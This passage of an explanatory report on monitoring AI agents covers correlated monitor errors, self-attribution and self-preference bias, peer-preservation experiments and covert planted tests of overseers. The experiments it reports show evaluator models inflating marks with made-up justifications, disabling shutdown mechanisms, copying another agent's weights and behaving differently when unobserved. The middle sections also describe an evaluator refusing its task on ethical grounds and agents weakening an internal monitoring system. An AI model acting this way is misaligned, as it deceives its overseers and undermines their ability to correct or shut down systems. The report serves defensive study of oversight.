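With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.6, this comes to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. The second monitor cuts the share of missed actions from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent, whereas an independent one would have cut it to 1 per cent. The second monitor misses 64 per cent of the actions that the first misses. Testing the second monitor alone wouldn't reveal this, because it still catches 90 per cent of all harmful actions.

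The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor. If each mistakes a harmful step for a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, and their errors have the same correlation as before, 6.4 per cent of harmful steps get past both.

Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. In general, *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* contain about as much information as

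n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For Kohli's nine, this is 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Some shared errors are to be expected because some cases are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty, measured this way, accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

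### How far models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. The researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

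Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even if different companies had built them. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A company that buys its monitor from another developer may therefore get one that shares more of its agent's errors than it realises.

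These percentages show how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong together, so they aren't values of *r*. They matter most when a monitor checks the agent's work by solving the problem itself, because the agent's mistake then passes if the monitor makes the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, since a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake.

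In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found similar favouritism when judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

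Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so Goel and colleagues built a measure of similarity that removes this effect. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, and score 0.5. (For yes-or-no answers from two equally accurate models, this score equals *r*.) All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to them, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy.

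The same study sorted 130 models by ability and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. To test for one, someone would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 test pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A correlation of that size implies a similar multiple. If two judges each err on 8 per cent of pairs, they would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent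 of pairs if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8 per cent, or 7.4 times as many, if the correlation were 0.56.

Even a differently built judge may repeat these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models" with three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on work that people had already graded, such as essays and chatbot replies. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and report their confidence but write no text. In the 84 cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts, against 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

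The human grades may be doubtful in many of these cases. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on work that several people had graded, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" could therefore be reasonable opinions that differed from the majority's.

Still, the result is a problem for companies that use a cheap monitor to read everything and pass only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. The expensive monitor never sees the cheap monitor's confident errors, and would probably have repeated them if it had. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement with the three language models as the second stage. It saved money, but even when they chose the best cut-off in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

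### Going easy on its own actions

Correlated error affects a monitor even when nothing indicates that the work is its own. Self-attribution bias, by contrast, is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the context presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues measured this bias by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user showed the model the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other two formats, the action appeared as the model's own output, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in its next one.

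The study tested ten frontier models, by the paper's count, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models judged, among other things, whether a code change worked, whether code was insecure, whether an action on a computer was risky (such as opening a phishing email), and whether an assistant should have sent confidential documents to outsiders.

When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a new conversation, it almost perfectly separated those that passed their tests from those that failed. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working change gets a better rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in the reply after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. At 0.89, it ranked the faulty change above the working one in about 11 of every 100 pairs, compared with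 one in 100 in a new conversation. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty code. Ratings of working code also rose, but by less.

In one of the security tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as its own. In the document test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

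The bias did not appear for every model on every task, and the tasks were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions, in which an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone asks about the first one. They also had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions on their own.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In the code tests, this method missed most of the problem. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's code in two formats that presented it as Claude's own earlier output, and Claude's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that the formats were harmless, but they had reduced GPT-5's AUROC to 0.89 and 0.92 when it rated its own code.

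The developer might then choose the wrong alarm threshold. For example, a monitor might flag any code it rates below 5 out of 10 and give other models' faulty code an average rating of 3. If it rates its own faulty code three points higher, the average becomes 6, and most of that code passes. To detect this leniency, the developer has to test the monitor on actions that the same model has just produced, in the format that the company will use.

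The difference also suggests that the model responds to something in its own work and not merely to the wording of the question. The model doesn't need to be told who wrote the code. When the researchers added a statement to the baseline format that the model itself, or another model, had written the code, average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10. These results can be explained without assuming that the model wants to protect another model from a bad evaluation.

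### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to have a new session of the model review the action without seeing the conversation that produced it. This was the baseline format in the code test, where it scored 0.99. Companies may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation because it is easier to set up and can reuse computation they have already paid for.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on a harder task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under different conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7. But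 a single review in the original session scored 27.1, and chance could explain the difference between that score and the fresh session's.

An earlier version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song later dropped one run because there was no way to confirm that its records were unedited model output. The advantage is statistically significant only if that run is included, so this small study leaves the question open.

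Reviews in fresh sessions found 27 per cent of the planted errors, and single reviews in the original session found 28 per cent. The fresh sessions did slightly better overall because fewer of their findings were false. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation but not the model's blind spots.

### Hiding who did the work

A monitor in a fresh session may still recognise its own style. Researchers have mostly studied this as self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own output over output from another source. Some self-preference is justified because the model's answer may be better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls it illegitimate only when independent judges prefer the other output.

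Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied questions about long texts that the judge had answered wrongly and a competitor had answered correctly. The more often a judge recognised its own answer, the more often it wrongly chose that answer. Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found the new versions just as good, but the judges chose them less often. Among four additional models, the share of these cases in which the judge picked the right answer rose from 29 to 32 per cent for Kimi-K2, from 27 to 34 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B, and by about three points for each of the other two.

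Even after the change, three of these four judges were still wrong about two times in three. Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the competitor's answer in the judge's own style, so that style could no longer reveal who wrote which answer, but this made the problem worse. Once the two answers sounded alike, the judge chose the one whose content it agreed with, which in these cases was its own wrong answer.

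Hiding authorship can therefore remove favouritism based on style, but it can't remove agreement with the reasoning. The agent might argue in its summary that the restore test is redundant because the backup software already checks for errors. A monitor built from the same model may find this argument convincing however it is worded.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related result for questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced each one. Even with the names hidden, the study found that models were more lenient towards their own wrong answers than their general readiness to accept wrong answers would explain.

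Some studies have probably overstated self-preference. A judge that finds a problem too hard may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and a study that doesn't account for this will count the choice as favouritism whenever the answer was the judge's own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated the bias with a corrected baseline. On a set of maths problems, the figure for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 29.4 to 4.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. The figure for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 46.6 to 18.9 per cent, still too large for chance to explain. The correction matters less for the results of Khullar and colleagues, because they compared ratings of the same action in different formats.

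To limit the damage, a company should remove the earlier conversation before addressing names or style. The code tests suggest that the conversation matters much more than a statement of authorship, and small wording changes help by only a few points.

### A monitor from another developer

Using a different model keeps a monitor from rating its own output. It also reduces correlated error, but studies disagree about how much. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product descriptions for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. Among the newest models they tested, the correlation was 0.40 between three Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers.

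The table uses the formula above to show what these correlations would mean for two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions.

| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Actions that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Gemini models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 4.6% |
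| Advanced models from different providers, Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 4.8% |

The findings may differ partly because *SynthAVE* appears to have counted the same model with different prompts as separate judges, which would make judges within a family look especially alike. The three Gemini judges were different models. The tasks also differed, and neither involved looking for harmful actions by an agent. A company would have to measure the correlation on its own cases before relying on any of these figures.

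Hossain and colleagues also tested judges on safety comparisons, a task closer to a monitor's work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right only 71 per cent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Buying monitors from three leading developers may therefore provide less protection on safety questions than three monitors with independent errors would.

Nobody has fully explained why models from different companies make similar errors. They may have learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Perplexity's Decider, for example, builds on a Qwen model, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, a form of training that rewards a model for preferring the better of two answers. The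 correlation between their small models fell from 0.17 to 0.15 after this training, so the training is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap much more than mixing suppliers did. The average correlation between the advanced models and five small, freely available ones was only 0.07. The small models were wrong on about 34 per cent of the test pairs, though, so the formula needs a version for monitors with different miss rates, *p* and *q*:

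pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

A strong monitor that misses 10 per cent and a weak one that misses 34 per cent would together miss about 4.4 per cent at this correlation. If the second monitor were instead a strong one from another provider, the pair would miss 4.8 per cent, so the weak one would be slightly more useful as a second check.

But a weak monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 34 per cent of harmless sessions, people would have to read 340,000 reports for every million harmless sessions. The company could use the strong monitor to sort these reports first, but that monitor would probably dismiss the same harmful actions it had missed before. Raising the weak monitor's alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the monitor miss more harmful actions.

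### When the same model is the best monitor available

A company may run its most capable agent on its most capable model. A monitor built on a different model would then make different mistakes, but probably more of them, and it might not understand what the agent was doing at all.

*PROVE* (2026), which tested ways of detecting false answers to questions about medical images, gives this argument some support. Checks by another model had an average AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.726 when models checked their own answers. But the other model was always GPT-5.4, the strongest checker in the study, so part of the improvement probably came from its ability. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Replacing GPT-5.4 with a weaker checker for the sake of variety could have made detection worse overall.

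Kohli's results are consistent with this. The best single judge did as well as the panel of nine on one set of questions and better on two others, because the weaker judges outvoted it when it was right. A safety team can avoid this by investigating any case that at least one monitor flags, so that weaker monitors can't outvote a stronger one.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers some evidence against letting a model check itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated several solutions to each problem, and a panel of models from other families chose among them better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. But the panel had several members while DeepSeek-V3.2 judged alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using different families.

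The general formula helps to show when a monitor's ability matters more than its difference from the agent. Suppose the agent mistakes 10 per cent of harmful steps for harmless ones, and a monitor built from the same model also misses 10 per cent. With *SynthAVE*'s correlation for judges of the same family, both miss 5.8 per cent of harmful steps. With the study's lower correlation for judges of different families, the agent and an outside monitor would both miss 6.1 per cent if the monitor's own miss rate were 20 per cent, and 5.1 per cent if it were 15. In this example, the outside monitor is the better choice only if its miss rate isn't much more than one and a half times that of the same-model monitor. These figures assume that the same-model monitor works in a fresh context. If it shares the agent's conversation, self-attribution bias is a further disadvantage.

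Choosing the strongest model for its overall accuracy can also be a mistake. Mahbub and Feng found that larger models were better judges in general but did markedly worse when their own answer was wrong. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate overall than Llama-4-Scout but less accurate on those cases. It also rated its own answers above other models' 73 per cent of the time, though they were better only 66 per cent of the time. A monitor matters most when the agent has made a mistake, so a company choosing between monitors should compare them on the agent's actual mistakes.

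A company that can afford two monitors can run the strongest model in a fresh context on every session and have a different model read the same sessions separately. A flag from either would be enough to bring in a person. The company should choose the second monitor by how many of the first one's misses it catches, and a model with a lower overall score may catch more of them than another leading model.

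## AI evaluators that protect another model

A second monitor with different blind spots helps only if it reports what it finds. It might recognise a harmful action but not report it, because reporting it would lead the developer to retrain or shut down the other model. In the formula R ≥ A + kD, a threat of shutdown could raise A, the value the monitor places on the other model's escape.

A model engages in peer-preservation when it acts, without being told to, to protect another model from shutdown or a bad evaluation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, and all of them protected other models in some way. Five came from US companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, came from Chinese start-ups.

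### Marking an agent that deserves to fail

In each scenario, the model worked as an agent for a fictional company called OpenBrain. One task was to mark 20 answers by another agent and write a report. According to a company document, OpenBrain would shut down any agent whose average fell below a pass mark, such as 80 per cent. The answers weren't good enough to pass, so an honest report would lead to the other agent's shutdown. In another task, the model graded an agent's financial results from A to C, and the correct grade was C, which also meant shutdown.

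The evaluator learned about its past dealings with the other agent from a company file, from the file plus a reminder in its instructions, or from a summary stored as its own memory. A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the memory version. The summary covered 47 rounds of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which the two agents could cooperate or exploit each other. A cooperative partner had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The researchers chose games because these were unrelated to the evaluation, so a high trust score gave the evaluator no professional reason to raise the other agent's marks.

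An evaluator may also give high marks because it can't do the maths or is generous to everyone. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same task without mentioning a shutdown policy and subtracted the pass rate from that version. Suppose an evaluator passes the failing agent in 40 of 100 runs when the policy is mentioned and in 15 of 100 when it isn't. Its score-inflation rate is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. An evaluator that passed the agent in 90 of 100 runs of both versions would have a rate of zero, although it would be useless as an overseer.

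### What "up to 99%" covers

The abstract reports peer-preservation at rates of "up to 99%". The most extreme results were for disabling shutdown and copying weights, not for evaluators falsifying marks. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives the figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials with a cooperative partner. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials.

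Neither the abstract nor Kahn's article gives a separate rate for inflated scores, so a company can't learn from the headline figure how often an AI evaluator would pass a failing agent. Gizmodo reported that GLM 4.7 chose misrepresentation more consistently than the other models. A company can prevent an evaluator from disabling a shutdown mechanism by giving it no access to the settings, but it can't prevent inflated scores this way, because an evaluator has to be able to write a report.

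The models' written reasoning is the best evidence that some knowingly inflated scores. The researchers gave them a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons for accepting wrong answers, noting that this would bring the other agent above the threshold. Shared blind spots or self-attribution bias wouldn't explain such notes.

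Some evaluators marked honestly when their instructions said the company would review their decisions, but protected the other agent when told that the process ran without human oversight. The instructions that mentioned review also threatened to retrain or replace evaluators that broke company policy, so the difference may come partly or wholly from that threat.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected the other agent openly, by refusing to complete the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the agent deserved an appeal. This obstructs the company's decision, but whoever reads the refusal knows that the evaluation is incomplete, so it isn't a suppressed flag.

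### A replication with five models

An independent team later repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The team tested only the behaviours for which Potter and colleagues had found statistically significant effects. It reports 50 runs per combination of model, scenario and relationship in its text, but 100 in one of its tables.

In most scenarios, the models again protected cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. With 50 runs, a model whose true rate is 50 per cent will usually have a measured rate between 36 and 64 per cent. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of 10 points, but it is a less likely explanation for a gap of more than 20.

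Potter's team also reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results from those it had published. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. When the replicators let models reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash copied the other agent's weights more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how an evaluator will behave under other settings or after an update, and a company would have to measure the rate again in either case.

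### The same protection for people

The replicators then tested four models with the same history of cooperation, but replaced the other agent with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. The models did not protect the employee significantly more or less than the AI agent. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but they would probably have revealed a strong preference for other AI models.

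This weakens the idea that the models act out of solidarity with other AI systems. An evaluator that is as reluctant to get a person fired as to get an agent shut down seems to be reacting to the harm itself, or to a story about it. Its behavior is more like that of Crozier's foremen, who sided with their own workers, than like collusion among AI systems.

An evaluator that passes faulty agents because it is reluctant to harm anyone is no more trustworthy than one that does so out of loyalty to them. If it passes 20 of every 100 agents that should fail, the company keeps 20 faulty agents in service in either case. A general reluctance to harm would also be a problem for companies that use AI models to assess their staff. Using a monitor from another developer might not solve it, because a monitor with no special loyalty to the agent could still be reluctant to harm anyone.

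Some models may also favour related models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how five newer models treated other AI models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for others. The behaviour studied included comforting a distressed agent, which is very different from falsifying a report. Cassel and colleagues also caution that seemingly considerate actions may have other causes. Still, a model could have both a general reluctance to cause harm and a preference for related models.

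### Judges that know where their verdict leads

An evaluator can become more lenient toward a model it has no history with. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set included no consequences. The other three each included one: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be permanently taken out of service, or models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

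The effect was usually largest for borderline responses, which presented potentially harmful information as general knowledge. The table shows the share of these responses that the judges marked unsafe on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Judge | No consequence stated | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to removal | High scores lead to wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
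| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The study's headline result is a drop from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent in the share of these responses that DeepSeek-R1 flagged, a relative fall of almost 30 per cent. The drop occurred when the instructions promised wide deployment, not when they threatened removal. Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise to make judges stricter, because a mistake would reach more people. But deployment also rewards the model under evaluation, so a judge that favoured the model would be lenient in this case too.

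The results for the threat of removal are harder to explain by a wish to protect the other model. Removal was the worst outcome for that model, yet threatening it lowered the rate of unsafe verdicts in the table by an average of only 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for retraining and 7.0 for deployment. Perhaps any announcement that an evaluation is important makes these judges flag less. The study can't rule this out, because its neutral instructions contained no announcement. Instructions that told the judge only that the company would archive the results would have been a better comparison.

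The typical effect was also much smaller than the headline result. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence, but the drops in their appendix's detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the leniency comes from HarmBench, where the average drop was 2.7 points, compared with about 0.5 on WildGuard, the other safety benchmark.

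Across the two benchmarks, judges became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16, and didn't change in the other ten. The paper's own count of 58 lenient results includes comparisons with no change. The 72 comparisons aren't independent, because each neutral result is the baseline for three of them. If one baseline happened to be high, all three would look lenient. There is probably a small effect, at least on HarmBench, but its size is uncertain.

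A judge can flag fewer responses without concealing violations it has detected. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly marked 10.0 per cent of HarmBench's clearly safe responses as unsafe when no consequence was stated, but only 7.3 per cent when one was. The judge may have required stronger evidence before flagging a response, which would explain why both false alarms and correct flags fell.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched this text for words related to the stated consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgements and concluded that people who read the reasoning would not notice the bias. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The absence of matches is also surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which could easily come up in a discussion of harmful content. Reading a sample of the reasoning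 would help to check whether the search worked.

If the result holds, it describes a different behaviour from Gemini 3 Pro's inflation of marks. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, another AI model classified Kimi K2.5's reasoning. In 99 per cent of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A company that reads its evaluators' reasoning might catch that kind of protection and still miss a small shift in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts.

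### Role-play, concern for others or collusion

The models may be imitating stories in their training data, many of which have a character who saves a friend. The experiment gave them a loyal partner whose existence was threatened, and a memory file that contains only this friendship is a strong hint that it matters. Earlier research also gives some reason for caution about such scenarios. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts didn't stress the importance of their goal.

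Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. The standard prompt did urge the model to plan carefully and keep working until it had finished, and said it needed no permission. This may have encouraged initiative, but the task was to evaluate the other agent by the company's rules, so pressure to complete it should have favoured honest scoring.

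Researchers can test for role-play by making the scenario less like a story. The follow-up includes versions that drop the advice about planning, replace the games with small talk about topics like weather and astronomy, or name the model's real developer instead of OpenBrain. If the evaluator stopped protecting the other model under these changes, role-play would be the more likely explanation for its earlier behavior. However, an evaluator that falsifies reports while playing a part would still mislead the company.

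Another possibility is that the models extend their concern for others too far. Developers train them to avoid causing harm, and a model may apply this training to an agent facing shutdown. This would explain why models gave human employees similar protection and why Claude Haiku 4.5 objected on ethical grounds. It also fits Cassel and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other models when helping them required less sacrifice.

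The replicators looked for when in training the behaviour appears, using OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published versions from several stages. The total amount of protective behaviour stayed about the same across three stages of training after the model had learned to use tools, so in this one model, later training neither created nor removed the tendency. The form of the behaviour did change: the model copied weights less often, but more often behaved differently when it believed that nobody was watching.

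In some cases, a model may also save another agent's weights because it predicts that the company will regret losing them. The follow-up tests this by comparing how models treat the weights and a customer database after the company has announced that it needs neither. This explanation could cover only cases where a model copies files, since a company gains nothing from a false score.

The third explanation is that the evaluator pursues a goal of its own, such as keeping an ally that may return the favour. The private notes about pass marks support this, as does the stronger protection of cooperative partners. But a model that hoped for favours would have little reason to protect an uncooperative partner, and all the models in the earlier version of the study did so to some extent. The replicators found that smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect other agents more than larger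 ones did, although the decline with size wasn't steady. If the behaviour depended on skilful planning, one would expect larger models to show more of it, unless they recognised the test and behaved better as a result.

The experiments show that some evaluators will act on another model's behalf without an agreement. This isn't collusion in the full sense, because the other model existed only in files the researchers wrote, and it never asked for help or offered anything. An actual agent might learn to exploit this tendency, for example by mentioning in its summary that a bad review would end its service.

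Song told Kahn that "we actually do not really know" why the models behave this way. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Keeping the consequences from the evaluator

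A company can reduce an evaluator's tendency to protect another agent, even without identifying the cause, by limiting the information the evaluator receives. The evaluator needs the marking criteria, but not the pass mark or the consequences for an agent that fails. It could mark each answer separately, while a simple program averages the marks and compares the result with the pass mark. An evaluator biased towards the agent would then lack the information to calculate how many marks to add. The company can also withhold the other agent's name and any record of past cooperation.

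In the backup case, the monitor's instructions might mention that the company retires any agent with three flags in a month. The monitor can recognise a deleted restore test without this information, so the company should leave it out. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend research into evaluations that hide the stakes from the judge.

Hiding the consequences of a low score works less well when the evaluator can guess them. A model that manages other agents may need to know which ones the company has replaced, and could infer from this what a low score leads to. Even an evaluator without this information may assume that companies replace agents that fail.

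## Covert tests of the overseer

Even if a company hides the consequences of a low score, its evaluator may guess them. The company can still test whether the evaluator reports what it sees by secretly adding cases whose right answers are already known. Counting flags on real sessions isn't enough, because nobody knows how many of those sessions deserved a flag. If the company plants 30 cases of deleted restore tests and the evaluator flags 27, the company knows that the evaluator let three pass.

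*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) lists many organisations that test their overseers covertly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US airport screening, superimposes images of bombs on screeners' X-ray displays and has testers smuggle in weapons. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as judging the quality of images, occasionally includes images whose quality is already known. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount.

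### Paying for the right answer

Rahman starts with a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself, so she hires a man to compare it with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either. So she secretly takes money from the till on some nights, and pays him only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others.

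In the formal version, a monitor called Robinson checks a worker called Friday. The owner asks Friday to work on a share *m* of days and to shirk on the rest. Robinson doesn't know which request Friday received. Robinson earns 1/*m* if he reports work on a day when the owner asked for work, and 1/(1 − *m*) if he reports shirking on a day when she asked for shirking. He earns nothing if his report doesn't match her request.

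With *m* = 0.9, a correct report of work pays 1.11 and a correct report of shirking pays 10. Suppose checking takes effort that Robinson values at 1. If he checks every day and tells the truth, he earns an average of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 1, net of effort. If he doesn't check, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 by always reporting work, or 0.1 × 10 = 1 by always reporting shirking. Guessing therefore earns him the same as checking. To make him prefer checking, the owner can raise both payments by half, so that checking earns him 2 and guessing only 1.5.

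A correct report of the rare answer has to pay more because that answer is harder to guess. If the owner paid the same amount for every correct report, Robinson could be right nine times out of ten by always reporting "work". The owner would then have to pay at least 10 per correct report to make checking worthwhile for Robinson, compared with an average of 2 under Rahman's contract.

Oddly, the contract pays Robinson nothing for reporting that Friday shirked on his own initiative. Rahman can ignore such days because Friday, who gets paid only if Robinson confirms his work, has no reason to disobey. But suppose Friday does disobey on a tenth of the days when he should work. In 100 days, he then shirks ten times on request and nine times on his own. Robinson can't tell the tests from the real violations, but he still does better to report all the shirking he sees, since those reports earn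 him 10 on each of the ten test days, while false reports of work would earn him only 1.11 on each of the other nine. The owner has to pay him slightly more to keep him checking, because some honest reports now earn nothing.

The owner also loses a day of Friday's work with each test. Rahman suggests that the owner could instead ask Friday for something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks, and pay Robinson for noticing. This would show that Robinson was paying attention, but a monitor who accurately reports a change of socks might still keep quiet about shirking.

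### When the worker knows which case is planted

Friday knows which days are tests because the owner tells him to shirk on those days. If he tells Robinson, Robinson can collect every payment without checking anything. Friday can also stop working altogether, since Robinson will report that he worked whenever the owner asked him to. Both get paid in full, and the owner sees a perfect record.

Rahman acknowledges that the contract doesn't rule out collusion. He notes that Robinson and Friday might not share the secret, since Robinson has no reason to listen if he expects Friday's hints to be worthless. A different set of payments can also remove Friday's reason to volunteer the information, but no payments can stop Robinson from buying it. He adds that the owner could prevent collusion by employing a second worker.

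The restaurant owner's method is safer in this respect. She takes the money herself, so the waiters don't know which nights are tests and can't sell that information. In general, it is harder for the overseen party to reveal a planted case if they had no part in making it.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an overseer suppresses a share *q* of the flags it should raise, at random. The chance that at least one of *n* covert tests exposes it is

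1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

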